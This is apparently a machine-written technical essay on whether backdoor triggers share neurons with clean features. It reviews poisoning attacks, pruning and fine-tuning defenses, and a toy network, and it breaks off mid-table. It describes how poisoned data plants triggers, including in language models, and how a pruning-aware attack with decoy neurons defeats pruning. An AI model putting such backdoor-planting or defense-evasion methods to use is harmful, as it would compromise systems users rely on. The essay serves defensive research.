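# Evidence that backdoor triggers share neurons with clean features in trained networks

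## The claim that backdoors sit in dormant neurons

A backdoor in a neural network is planted behavior that appears only when an input carries a trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, a noise in a voice recording or a phrase in a prompt. The network works normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor, and removing it requires looking inside the network. In 2017 and 2018, a group at New York University proposed the first influential idea about where to look, which was that the trigger works through neurons that stay silent on normal inputs. If that is right, a defender can find and delete the idle neurons with little effect on how the network handles normal inputs. Researchers still run defenses based on this idea in 2026, although a good deal of later evidence indicates that triggers work through neurons that normal inputs also use.

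### Neurons, triggers and poisoned data

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. The early backdoor work mostly used a function named ReLU, for rectified linear unit, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

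activation = max(0, w · x + b)

A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is the incoming values, w the weights and b the bias, so its output can be exactly zero. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) call a neuron "active" when its output is greater than zero and "dormant" when it is zero. But their defense ranks neurons by average activation over many inputs, and there "dormant" also covers neurons whose average is only close to zero.

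Most of the image networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces one output channel, which is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. When researchers describe removing a neuron from such a layer, they mean removing one channel and its filter.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights and biases step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on the training examples. An attacker can exploit this without changing the algorithm by copying some training examples, adding the trigger to the copies, giving them whatever label the attacker wants, and mixing them in with the rest. This is called data poisoning, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. The trained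 network fits both the clean and the poisoned examples.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how well such an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. It has to stay high, or the user will reject the network. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants.

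The amount of poisoned data an attack needs varies widely. The digit-recognition experiments behind the dormant-neuron idea used poisoning rates of 10% to 50%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every size of model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The observations that follow come from small, heavily poisoned networks, which are very different from the systems people now worry about.

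### What the first experiments found

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. They first imagine the simplest backdoor, a second network that detects the trigger and a merging layer that overrides the normal answer whenever the detector fires. The attacker cannot add these parts, because the user has specified the architecture and would notice them. Poisoned training therefore has to find weights that fit the detector into the existing network. This picture of a separate detector inside a network that otherwise works normally is already close to the claim that backdoors have their own neurons.

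Their first test case was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in clean images. In one version of the attack, the poisoned network labeled more than 99% of triggered images of a digit i as i + 1. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data. When Gu and his co-authors plotted the first-layer filters, some filters appeared to serve only to recognize the trigger.

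Gu and colleagues looked for dedicated filters again in a more realistic network, trained to detect and classify US traffic signs, with stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. They did not find any. They suggest that this is partly because signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its trigger detector gradually over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, however, they compared each neuron's average activation on clean images with its average on triggered images. They report that three groups of neurons fire if and only if the trigger is present, and that the trigger does not affect the other neurons. The 2019 journal version of *BadNets* lists the existence of these "backdoor neurons" among the paper's new observations.

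A map of average activations shows that certain neurons respond to the trigger, but not that the backdoor depends on them. A further experiment in the same work comes closer to a causal test. The researchers kept the convolutional layers of the poisoned US network and retrained the rest on clean Swedish traffic signs, as a user might when adapting a downloaded network. The backdoor partly survived. The Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones, and the same neurons fired in response to the trigger. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 100 before retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 30.8%. Amplifying these neurons made the backdoor much stronger, so they do contribute to it.

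But accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, which is some evidence against the claim that the neurons fire only with the trigger. According to the journal version, the factor k applied to the biases as well as the weights. In that case a neuron that is off stays off, since a negative sum times 100 is still negative. Neurons that were silent on every clean sign would have passed on nothing at any value of k, and clean accuracy should not have changed. Presumably they did fire a little on clean Swedish signs. However, the 2017 text mentions only the weights, and if the biases were left unchanged, a silent neuron could begin to fire and this inference would fail. Either way, the test used Swedish signs, so it does not directly contradict what the maps show for US signs.

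A year later, Liu and colleagues rebuilt the traffic-sign attack and two attacks by other groups, one on face recognition and one on speech recognition. They found backdoor neurons in the face and speech networks as well. This replication extended the observation to other tasks, triggers and architectures, but it was not independent, since Dolan-Gavitt and Garg co-wrote both papers.

Their explanation was that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn to misbehave on triggered inputs while still behaving on clean ones, and that the dormant neurons seemed to be where that capacity was. The spare capacity is hard to dispute, but it doesn't have to be in dormant neurons. Neurons that are already busy may have room for an extra behavior, for instance if a neuron's moderate output means one thing and its very high output another. The evidence for placing the capacity in dormant neurons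 was the activation maps.

### The pruning defense

*BadNets* closed by suggesting that defenders might find parts of a network that never activate during validation and inspect them. Liu and his co-authors deleted them instead. Their pruning defense needs only the suspect network and a set of clean inputs. The defender runs the clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of every neuron in one layer. The defender then removes the neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average, and measures clean accuracy after each removal until it drops below a preset threshold. Liu and his co-authors pruned only the last convolutional layer, arguing that later layers encode features more sparsely and that pruning there affects the network's behavior more.

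The defender never sees the attack success rate, because the trigger is secret, so the method relies on the order in which neurons are removed. The paper describes roughly three phases. The first removes neurons that are active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. The second removes neurons that the trigger activates but clean inputs do not, so attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. The third reaches neurons that clean inputs use, so clean accuracy starts to fall and the defender stops. The defender cannot tell the first two phases apart, because clean accuracy stays flat in both, and hopes that the backdoor is gone before accuracy drops.

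In the 2018 experiments, pruning mostly disabled the backdoors. In all three networks, attack success fell sharply once between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original value. For the speech network, whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels, that is between 174 and 210 channels. The table gives the results when pruning stopped at a 4% loss in clean accuracy.

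| Task | Trigger | Poisoned training data | Clean accuracy before pruning | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A particular pair of sunglasses | Sunglasses on the faces of 180 of 1,283 people, labeled as one target person | 97.8% | 99% | 0% |
| Speech recognition (ten digits) | A noise pattern | 300 triggered samples added to 3,000 clean ones | 99% | 77% | 13% |
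| Traffic signs | A Post-it note | A triggered copy of every training image | 85% | 98% | 35% |

The traffic-sign row needs some care because the attack had no particular target and counted as a success whenever the sticker led to a wrong answer. The paper's success rate is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs, so even a network trained without a backdoor can score above zero. In the *BadNets* experiments, one such network got 90.0% of clean signs right and 82.0% of signs with a yellow square on them, an "attack success" of about 9%. Some of the remaining 35% may therefore be ordinary confusion over a sign with something stuck to it, though most of it probably is not.

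The late, sharp fall in attack success also has at least two possible explanations. The trigger neurons may have come later in the order because they had small but real activations on clean inputs, which would mean they were never truly dormant. Or they may have been scattered among the dead neurons, since a ranking by clean activation cannot distinguish a neuron that is dead on all inputs from one that activates only on the trigger if both average exactly zero on clean inputs. In that case, the backdoor would have kept working until only a few trigger neurons were left.

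Liu and his co-authors tested only convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and they say they cannot be sure that the defense applies to other architectures. They also built an attack that evades pruning, and countered it by pruning the network and then training it further on clean data, a combination they named fine-pruning.

Even so, the ranking became a standard baseline. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which studies networks whose neurons communicate in discrete spikes, ranks neurons by their average firing rate on clean samples and removes the quietest first. Its rationale is much the same as the 2018 paper's, that the backdoor hides in unused capacity. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies the same ordering to a component of models that handle both images and text. It prunes as much as it can, up to 95%, without letting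 performance on clean data fall more than 2.5% below the baseline.

### Three claims inside the premise

The claim that backdoors sit in dormant neurons supports the pruning defense only if three conditions hold. First, the neurons that respond to the trigger must be quiet on clean inputs, or the ranking will not reach them in time. Second, the network must keep its clean accuracy without them. Third, removing them must be enough to disable the backdoor. When pruning works, as it did on the face network, all three conditions hold well enough in that case. When it fails, the result alone does not show which condition was false, since some can hold while others fail.

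If the trigger neurons are active on clean inputs but other neurons carry the same information, deleting the trigger neurons would remove the backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Only the claim that they are quiet would be false, yet the pruning defense could fail, because it removes the quietest neurons first and may reach its accuracy limit before it gets to the trigger neurons. A defender with a better way of choosing neurons could still succeed. An attacker can also deliberately make the trigger neurons active on clean inputs, as Liu and his co-authors did in an attack built to evade pruning.

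A neuron's average activation on clean inputs is related to how much the network loses when the neuron is removed, but only an output of exactly zero on every clean input guarantees that removal won't change any clean result. A neuron in a digit classifier might be off for nine digits and strongly on for the tenth, so its average is low even though the network may need it to recognize that digit. A small output can also have a large effect if the next layer multiplies it by a large weight. Researchers who prune networks to save computation met this problem before anyone pruned for security. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) treats the change in loss after actually removing a parameter as the best measure of its importance, but uses other criteria because testing every parameter this way takes too much computation. Average activation is one such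 substitute. *ToxScreen* (2026) pruned backdoored language models using criteria other than average activation, and one backdoor that altered sentiment persisted while the model's general ability declined.

The remaining question is whether removing the dormant neurons is sufficient to disable the backdoor. A trigger might activate a handful of otherwise silent neurons and also shift many ordinary ones slightly. A defender could find the handful on an activation map and delete them without hurting performance on clean inputs, but the small shifts might still add up to the attacker's answer. This could explain the 13% on speech and the 35% on traffic signs. Those figures could be explained equally well by trigger neurons that ranked too high for the pruning to reach before it stopped. A curve of attack success against the number of pruned neurons doesn't show which explanation is right. That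 requires measuring what the trigger does to each neuron's activation, and how removing that neuron changes the network's output on clean and triggered inputs.

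## What counts as a shared neuron

Papers that report overlap between backdoors and clean features use "shared" in three senses. Some mean that clean and triggered inputs both activate a neuron. Some mean that removing the neuron harms both the clean behavior and the backdoor. Others report that a layer's outputs for clean and triggered inputs lie close together or mix (entangled representations), without examining single neurons. If removing a ReLU neuron harms both behaviors, some inputs of each kind must activate it, because removing an output that is already zero changes nothing. The three senses do not otherwise imply one another, so a paper that establishes one has usually not established the others.

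### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy network makes the differences concrete. It sorts inputs into classes A, C and T, and the attacker wants triggered inputs to come out as T. The last hidden layer has three ReLU neurons, h, g and d. They feed three class scores, and the highest score wins:

A = 1

C = h

T = 3h + 5g − 8

The trigger sets h to 6 and leaves g and d alone. The neuron d is always 0.

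| Input | h | g | Score for A | Score for C | Score for T | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −8 | A |
| Clean C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | C |
| Clean T | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | T |
| A or C with the trigger | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 10 | T |

On clean inputs, neuron h detects class C and neuron g detects class T. The backdoor also uses h. As h increases, the score for T rises three times as fast as the score for C, so T overtakes C once h passes 4. No clean input raises h that high.

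### Both kinds of input activate the neuron

The pruning defense ranks neurons by mean clean activation, which is the simplest measure of the lot:

mean clean activation of neuron k = average of a_k(x) over clean inputs x

where a_k(x) is the neuron's output. If the three classes are equally common, the mean is 0.67 for h, 1 for g and 0 for d. A defender who prunes in rising order therefore deletes d first, to no effect, and then h. But the ranking contains no information about the trigger, so the numbers alone don't reveal whether h or g carries the backdoor.

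Averaging over triggered inputs as well does not quite solve this. Most neurons that fire for a plain stop sign will also fire for one with a sticker on it, because it is still a stop sign. In the toy network, g fires on T inputs with or without the trigger, yet the attack works without g. If activity on both kinds of input were enough, nearly every working neuron would count as shared, so the claim is interesting only for neurons that respond to the trigger itself.

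Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measure that response with the trigger-activated change:

trigger-activated change of channel k = (1/|D|) · Σ ‖F_k(x) − F_k(δ(x))‖₂, summed over x in D

D is a set of test inputs, |D| is their number, δ(x) is the input x with the trigger added, and F_k(x) is the output of channel k. That output is a map, so the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two maps at every position. For a single number, this is the absolute difference. The trigger moves h by 6 on A and T inputs and by 4 on C inputs, so the trigger-activated change of h is 16/3, or 5.33. For g and d it is 0.

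This finds the neuron that the trigger acts on, but it doesn't show whether clean inputs activate that neuron too. If h did not activate on any clean input, its value would be 6, which is close to 5.33. Showing that a neuron is shared by activation requires both numbers. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports such sharing in a sunglasses backdoor retrained with other settings, where clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons.

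A large change may also have no effect, since the next layer may give the neuron almost no weight. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes high values to mean that a neuron contributes more to the backdoor, which is a sensible guess, but the formula does not measure contribution. Zheng and colleagues' definition of F_k, read literally, also stops before the ReLU, so a sum that rises from −10 to −2 would count as a large change even though the neuron outputs zero both times.

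Other papers compare activations slightly differently. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a defense by Wang and colleagues that reconstructs a likely trigger, averages each neuron's activation over clean inputs and over triggered ones, and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. For h this also gives 5.33. The two measures differ when the trigger raises a neuron's activation on some inputs and lowers it on others, because those changes cancel in the averages. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, a 2022 paper by Zheng's group, uses the moments of the two distributions, such as the mean and the variance, rather than the average alone.

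Trigger-activated change is a tool for researchers only, because computing it requires the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) calls it an oracle metric for this reason. Zheng and colleagues replace it with something a defender can calculate from the weights alone, an upper bound on what they call the channel Lipschitz constant:

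channel Lipschitz constant of channel k in layer l ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1})

The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in the channel's output and the change in the input that caused it. The bound multiplies the size of the channel's own weights, w_k, by the most that each earlier layer can stretch a vector, σ(W). The earlier factors are the same for every channel in a layer, so only the channel's own weights affect its ranking within that layer. In the backdoored network that Zheng and colleagues plot, the bound correlates well with trigger-activated change. But the bound covers every possible change to the input, so a channel that reacts strongly to an ordinary feature can also score high.

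### Removing the neuron harms both behaviors

A causal test has to remove the neuron and see what happens. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, define two quantities for each filter k:

clean loss change = E[L(F₋ₖ(x), y)] − E[L(F(x), y)]

backdoor loss change = E[L(F₋ₖ(δ(x)), S(y))] − E[L(F(δ(x)), S(y))]

F is the whole network and F₋ₖ is the same network with every weight of filter k set to zero. L is the loss, y is the correct label, S(y) is the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over a test set. A positive clean loss change means that the network handles clean inputs worse without the filter. A positive backdoor loss change means that the attack works worse without it. (The paper shortens "clean loss change" to CLC, which in Zheng and colleagues' paper stands for the channel Lipschitz constant.)

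Li and colleagues sort filters into four groups by how much removing each one raises the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Removing a backdoor filter mainly raises the backdoor loss, and removing a clean filter mainly raises the clean loss. Removing a hybrid filter raises both, and removing a redundant filter raises neither by much. The researcher picks the thresholds that separate the groups.

The toy network has one neuron in three of these groups. The loss here is cross-entropy, which is the usual choice for classifiers and equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label in question. Attack success is measured on triggered A and C inputs.

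| Neuron | Mean clean activation | Trigger-activated change | Clean loss change | Backdoor loss change | Clean accuracy without it | Attack success without it | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.67 | 5.33 | 0.33 | 6.20 | 67% | 0% | Hybrid |
| g | 1 | 0 | 3.10 | 0.01 | 67% | 100% | Clean |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | Redundant |

Removing h ends the attack, but clean C inputs then score 0 for C and 1 for A, so clean accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. A defender running the pruning defense would stop there and have to either restore h, which also restores the backdoor, or accept a network that never recognizes class C.

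Removing g lowers clean accuracy by exactly as much as removing h, but changes clean loss about nine times as much. This is because the network still gives a C input a 27% probability of being C without h, but gives a T input almost no chance of being T without g. A threshold on loss change can therefore miss a neuron that a whole class depends on.

Removing every filter one by one takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues use a shortcut when they need clean loss changes for a whole network. They multiply the filter's weights by the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights and flip the sign. This can be inaccurate because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and deleting a filter is a much larger one. For h, the shortcut gives a clean loss change of 0.16, half the true value (assuming h has no bias). Li and colleagues do not apply it to the backdoor loss, where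 it would give 0.15 instead of 6.20. The network assigns such a high probability to T on triggered inputs that weakening h slightly barely changes the loss. They also take the absolute value of the result, since a single filter's signed loss change does not fully reflect how much its removal disturbs the predictions. The absolute value does not help find hybrid filters, because it treats a filter that helps the network the same as one that hurts it.

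Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, a defense for malware classifiers, score triggered inputs against their true label instead of the attacker's:

backdoor sensitivity of neuron k = E[L(F(δ(x)), y)] − E[L(F₋ₖ(δ(x)), y)]

The result is large when removing the neuron restores the correct label. For a classifier with two classes, malicious and benign, this is much the same as Li and colleagues' measure, because an input that no longer gets the attacker's label gets the correct one. With three classes, the input may get another wrong label instead. Without h, for example, the network labels a triggered C input as A rather than T.

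Nguyen and his co-authors concede that their definition ignores joint effects between neurons. This gap can be serious. Suppose the toy network had a fourth neuron, k, which is silent on clean inputs, rises to 6 with the trigger and adds 3k to the score for T. A triggered A or C input would still score 10 for T if the defender removed only h or only k. Each neuron's backdoor loss change would therefore be close to zero, even though together they make up the entire backdoor. The pruning defense would delete k without changing the network's clean outputs, and the attack would still work through h.

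Some papers infer sharing without measuring it neuron by neuron. *Temporal Poisoning* found that pruning the least active neurons left its backdoors nearly intact while clean accuracy fell by 4 points, and concludes that the trigger relies on neurons the network also uses for its normal task. The result does show that the backdoor can survive without the least active neurons, but the neurons that carry it could be moderately active on clean inputs and still be unnecessary for the normal task.

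A defender may be able to cap a hybrid neuron's output instead of keeping or deleting the neuron. No clean input pushes h above 2, so capping its output at 2 leaves clean accuracy at 100%. Triggered A and C inputs then score 1 for A, 2 for C and −2 for T, so the attack fails, although triggered A inputs are misclassified as C. Thus h is shared by both activation and causal contribution, but its clean and backdoor uses can still be separated by activation strength. *UNIT* (2024) and *MM-BD* (2022) describe defenses that cap activations because triggers tend to produce unusually large ones.

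### The layer's representations mix

A layer's representation of an input is the set of outputs of all its neurons, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Backdoor detection methods often assume that triggered and clean inputs end up in different places. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, state the assumption for the layer just before the class scores: poisoned and clean training samples with the target label form separate clusters, while samples with each of the other labels form a single cluster.

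Several measures can quantify how close triggered samples are to clean ones. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) uses the distance from a triggered sample to the center of the target class's clean samples. The soft nearest neighbor loss, which some attacks train on, compares distances between individual points instead.

In the toy network, clean T inputs sit at (h, g, d) = (0, 3, 0) and triggered A and C inputs at (6, 0, 0), a distance of √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7. Clean A inputs are only 3 away from clean T inputs, and clean C inputs about 3.6. Triggered inputs are therefore farther from clean T inputs than clean A or C inputs are, so the representations are not entangled even though the neuron h is shared.

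Qi and his co-authors give two explanations for why backdoors produce separate clusters. One is that the network learns such a strong signal for the trigger that it overrides everything else in the image. The other is that the network learns the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with the main task's features. The jump of h to 6 fits the first explanation and occurs on a neuron that clean inputs also use. A shortcut might well have its own neurons. Separate clusters can therefore appear whether the trigger shares neurons with clean features or has dedicated ones.

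Entangled representations do not prove that neurons are shared, either. Suppose the trigger leaves h unchanged but raises another neuron, which is 0 on all clean inputs, to 0.1. If that neuron feeds the score for T through a weight of 200, a triggered A input scores 200 × 0.1 − 8 = 12 for T, and the attack works. The backdoor relies entirely on a neuron that clean inputs don't use, yet the triggered input is only 0.1 away from the clean A inputs and would be nearly impossible to tell from them on a plot. It is still about 3 away from the clean T inputs, so whether the representations count as entangled depends on which clean inputs the researcher compares them with.

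What counts as shared also depends on the layer being measured. *FLARE* (2024) plotted clean and poisoned samples at several depths. For one attack, which gives each class its own wrong label, the clusters were clearly separated in shallow and middle layers but much less so in deeper ones. A distance measured at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network.

### Channels, weights and directions

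Two papers can also reach different conclusions about sharing because they define "neuron" differently. Liu and colleagues count a whole channel as one neuron, as do Zheng and colleagues. In the malware network that Nguyen and his co-authors studied, the layers are not convolutional, and a neuron is a single unit. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) treats each position in a channel's map as a neuron, though it gives all positions in the map the same cap. This choice can matter for small triggers. On a map of 64 positions, a sticker that produces a value of 64 at one position and 0 elsewhere has the same average as a clean texture that produces 1 everywhere. A cap on each position would limit the spike, but ranking channels by their average would not distinguish the sticker from the texture.

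Li and colleagues use "neuron" at a much finer scale, for the individual weights inside a filter. They measure loss changes filter by filter and find filters that contribute to both clean and backdoor behavior, which contradicts the common assumption that backdoor and clean filters hardly overlap. But they assume that the two behaviors are separate at the level of weights, so they treat a hybrid filter as a mixture of clean weights and backdoor weights. A filter can have thousands of weights to divide between the two. Each filter in the last convolutional layer of the speech network that Liu and colleagues pruned has 384 × 3 × 3 = 3,456.

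The reason given for the assumption is that attackers design backdoors not to affect clean performance, so the two tasks should be highly independent. This argument isn't strong, because the toy backdoor doesn't affect clean performance either, yet it runs through the neuron that recognizes class C. The toy network's output weights do fit the assumption, since h feeds C through a weight of 1 and T through a weight of 3, and setting the 3 to zero stops the attack without affecting clean performance. The assumption is harder to defend for the weights going into a neuron. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it has no separate weights for a trigger in the corner. If the trigger and a clean feature excite the filter through the same input channels, they use the same weights.

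Li and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that backdoor filters contain extra weights for the trigger. In their plots, most backdoor filters have larger weights overall than clean filters with the same clean loss change. But this could also happen if the same weights served both the trigger and clean features, and training had made them larger. Distinguishing between these explanations would require removing individual weights and recording both the clean and backdoor losses, but Li and colleagues
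 report loss changes only for whole filters.

A backdoor may instead be spread across the network, with no particular neurons responsible for it. Xu and colleagues built an attack that does this. Suppose a trigger raises each of 512 channels by 0.1, and the next layer adds them up. The sum rises by 51.2, which could easily change the answer, but each channel has a trigger-activated change of only 0.1, and removing one channel reduces the effect by about 0.2%. The natural unit here is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons' outputs.

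Counting shared neurons can also overstate how hard it is to separate a trigger from a clean feature, because the two can change the same neurons in different directions. Suppose two neurons both normally output 5. A clean feature raises both to 6, while the trigger raises the first to 6 and lowers the second to 4. The next layer can detect the clean feature from the sum of the two outputs and the trigger from their difference. Both neurons respond to the feature and to the trigger, so deleting either neuron could damage both behaviors. A defender who knew the right direction could instead remove the trigger's signal and keep the clean feature's by holding the difference at zero and leaving the sum unchanged.

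## The pruning-aware attack of 2018

Liu and colleagues introduced the pruning defense and an attack that defeats it in the same paper. They built networks for face, speech and traffic-sign recognition in which the clean behavior and the backdoor use the same neurons. This "pruning-aware attack" was the first constructive proof that a backdoor can work without dormant neurons. They also argued that sharing neurons makes a backdoor easier to remove by retraining, but their results support this claim much less well than the first.

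### Decoy neurons

The attacker is again an outside party who trains the network for the user and must use the user's architecture. They control the data and the training procedure and can set weights by hand.

The attacker first trains the network on clean data, then removes neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, much as a defender would. Next, they train the smaller network on poisoned data. If it can't learn both the clean task and the backdoor, they put a neuron back and train again, repeating this until clean accuracy and attack success are both high enough. The backdoor now works without the neurons that a defender would delete first. Because the user would notice missing neurons, the attacker then restores them with their old weights and lowers their biases.

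A ReLU neuron outputs zero if its bias is low enough. The neurons the attacker removed were dormant at the time, but training on poisoned data may since have changed the layers that feed them. Their old weights and biases might then no longer keep them dormant, which is presumably why the attacker has to lower the biases.

The restored neurons act as decoys. They come lowest in the defender's ranking, so the defender deletes them first. Deleting them affects neither clean accuracy nor the backdoor, because they are silent on both clean and triggered inputs. With an ordinary backdoor, the defender would next delete neurons that only the trigger activates. The pruning-aware attack leaves no such neurons, so the defender next deletes neurons that clean inputs use. Clean accuracy starts to fall, and the defender stops with the backdoor still in place.

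The defender cannot tell this from a successful defense, since in both cases clean accuracy stays flat for a long time and then drops. The decoys don't look suspicious either, because they have the same weights they would have in an honestly trained network, where they would also be dormant.

### Activation maps and pruning curves

In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, a larger share than in the network with the ordinary backdoor. Both kinds of input activated the same remaining neurons. About 15% of the neurons were active in the speech network, or roughly 38 of 256 channels, and about 3% were active in the traffic-sign network.

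Activity on both clean and triggered inputs is usually weak evidence of sharing, but here the silent neurons make it stronger. A neuron that outputs zero when the trigger is present passes no information about the trigger to the next layer. So if the 84% really are silent, information about the sunglasses can reach later layers only through the other 16%, which clean faces also activate. However, the maps show averages, so a neuron that fires for only a few images could still look dormant.

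Pruning then failed on all three networks, in different ways:

- In the face network, clean accuracy fell first. By the time attack success dropped, the network recognized fewer than 23% of clean faces.
- In the speech network, clean accuracy and attack success fell gradually together. Pruning had cut the ordinary backdoor's success to 13% for a 4% loss of clean accuracy. Getting the same protection against the pruning-aware attack cost 55%, which leaves a clean accuracy of about 44%.
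- In the traffic-sign network, clean accuracy fell while attack success stayed high.

Before any defense, the pruning-aware attack performed nearly as well as the ordinary backdoor in the speech and face networks. The speech network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%, against 99.0% with the ordinary backdoor, and the attack worked about equally often in both. The face network was similar. In the traffic-sign network, clean accuracy was 82.0% instead of 84.9%, and attack success was 89.9% instead of 99.1%. Since only 3% of that layer was active, the network may have had too few active neurons for both behaviors.

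The speech curve is the better evidence that individual neurons contribute causally to both clean recognition and the backdoor, because removing active neurons hurt both. In the face network, the attack kept working after the defender deleted many neurons that face recognition needed, so the backdoor either didn't depend on those neurons or could work with the remaining ones.

The face result might also be explained by how common the target label was in training. Poisoned training gave the target person's label to sunglasses pictures of 180 people, which made up at least 12% of the training images. A badly damaged network might give almost any face such a common label, and this would count as attack success. Liu and colleagues did not report how often the pruned network gave that label to people without the sunglasses. They also did not measure how removing each neuron changes the clean and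 backdoor losses. Their experiments therefore show sharing by activation in one layer, but only suggest sharing by causal contribution.

### Activation strength and suppression

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations of how clean and triggered inputs can use the same neurons and still produce different outputs. One is that the network could encode the trigger by how strongly a neuron fires rather than by which neurons fire. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so it can vary enough to do this. The neuron h in the toy network works this way.

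Later work on other backdoors gives this idea some support. *UNIT* trained backdoored image classifiers and used an attribution method to pick out the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for triggered inputs. Across 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, these neurons had much higher activations on the triggered ones. But a dormant neuron that the trigger switches on would also show a large increase, so the comparison supports coding by strength only where the neuron is already active on clean images. *UNICORN* (2023) cites a more relevant finding from 2019, by a different Liu and colleagues, that setting certain neurons to a narrow range of activation greatly raised the probability of the attacker's label. This suggests that the exact level of activation can matter, as well as whether the neuron is on.

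The other explanation is suppression, where the trigger turns off neurons that clean inputs activate. To see how this could work, suppose a variant of the toy network has a neuron p that outputs 3 on clean A and C inputs and 0 on clean T inputs, and the score for T is now 5 − 2p. The score for A is still 1, and the score for C is still h, which is 2 on C inputs and 0 on the others. Clean A and C inputs score −1 for T and clean T inputs score 5, so the network classifies them all correctly. If the trigger lowers p to 0 without changing h, triggered A and C inputs also score 5 for T, and the network classifies them as T.

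Pruning p would set its output to 0 on every input, which is what the trigger does. The network would then output T for every input, so clean accuracy would fall to 33% while attack success stayed at 100%. Capping p's output would stop a backdoor that relies on high activation, but not this one, because the trigger lowers p's activation.

The face network's pruning curve looks a little like this, since clean accuracy collapses long before attack success does. This is only weak evidence for suppression, because a backdoor spread redundantly over the active neurons could produce the same curve. Liu and colleagues did not test which mechanism their networks used, and a network could use both.

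### The argument that sharing helps fine-tuning

A defender with the computing power can also fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on clean data, usually in smaller steps. In the 2018 experiments, fine-tuning the speech network's architecture took less than an hour, while training it from scratch can take days.

Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can't do much about an ordinary backdoor, because clean data don't activate its neurons. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For a ReLU neuron with output a and incoming values x, a single input gives

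gradient of L with respect to w = (∂L/∂a) · x if w · x + b > 0, and 0 if w · x + b < 0

During fine-tuning on clean data, a neuron that is off for every clean input gets no gradient on its incoming weights. Its outgoing weights get none either, because their gradients are proportional to the neuron's activation, which is zero. But if clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, clean data produce gradients there, and fine-tuning will change the weights that carry the backdoor.

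The original toy network shows how this could remove a backdoor. A clean C input scores 2 for C and 1 for A, which gives C a probability of only 72%, so fine-tuning raises the weight from h to the score for C. If nothing else changed, the network would stop classifying a triggered input as T once that weight passed 10/6, or about 1.67, because the score for C, which is 6 times the weight, would then exceed T's score of 10. The network would output C, which may still be wrong but is not the attacker's target.

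But the size of the gradient depends on how well the network already handles clean inputs. For a clean C input, the gradient on the same weight is (p_C − 1) · h, where p_C is the probability the network gives to C. When p_C is 72%, the gradient's size is 0.56. At 99.9% it would be 0.002, and fine-tuning would hardly move the weight even though h is active. The argument shows that fine-tuning can change shared neurons, but not that it will change them enough, or in the right direction, to harm the backdoor.

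### What the 2018 results show

Liu and colleagues tried both fine-tuning alone and pruning followed by fine-tuning (fine-pruning) on the ordinary and pruning-aware versions of each network. The table shows attack success rates.

| Network | Backdoor | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
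| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
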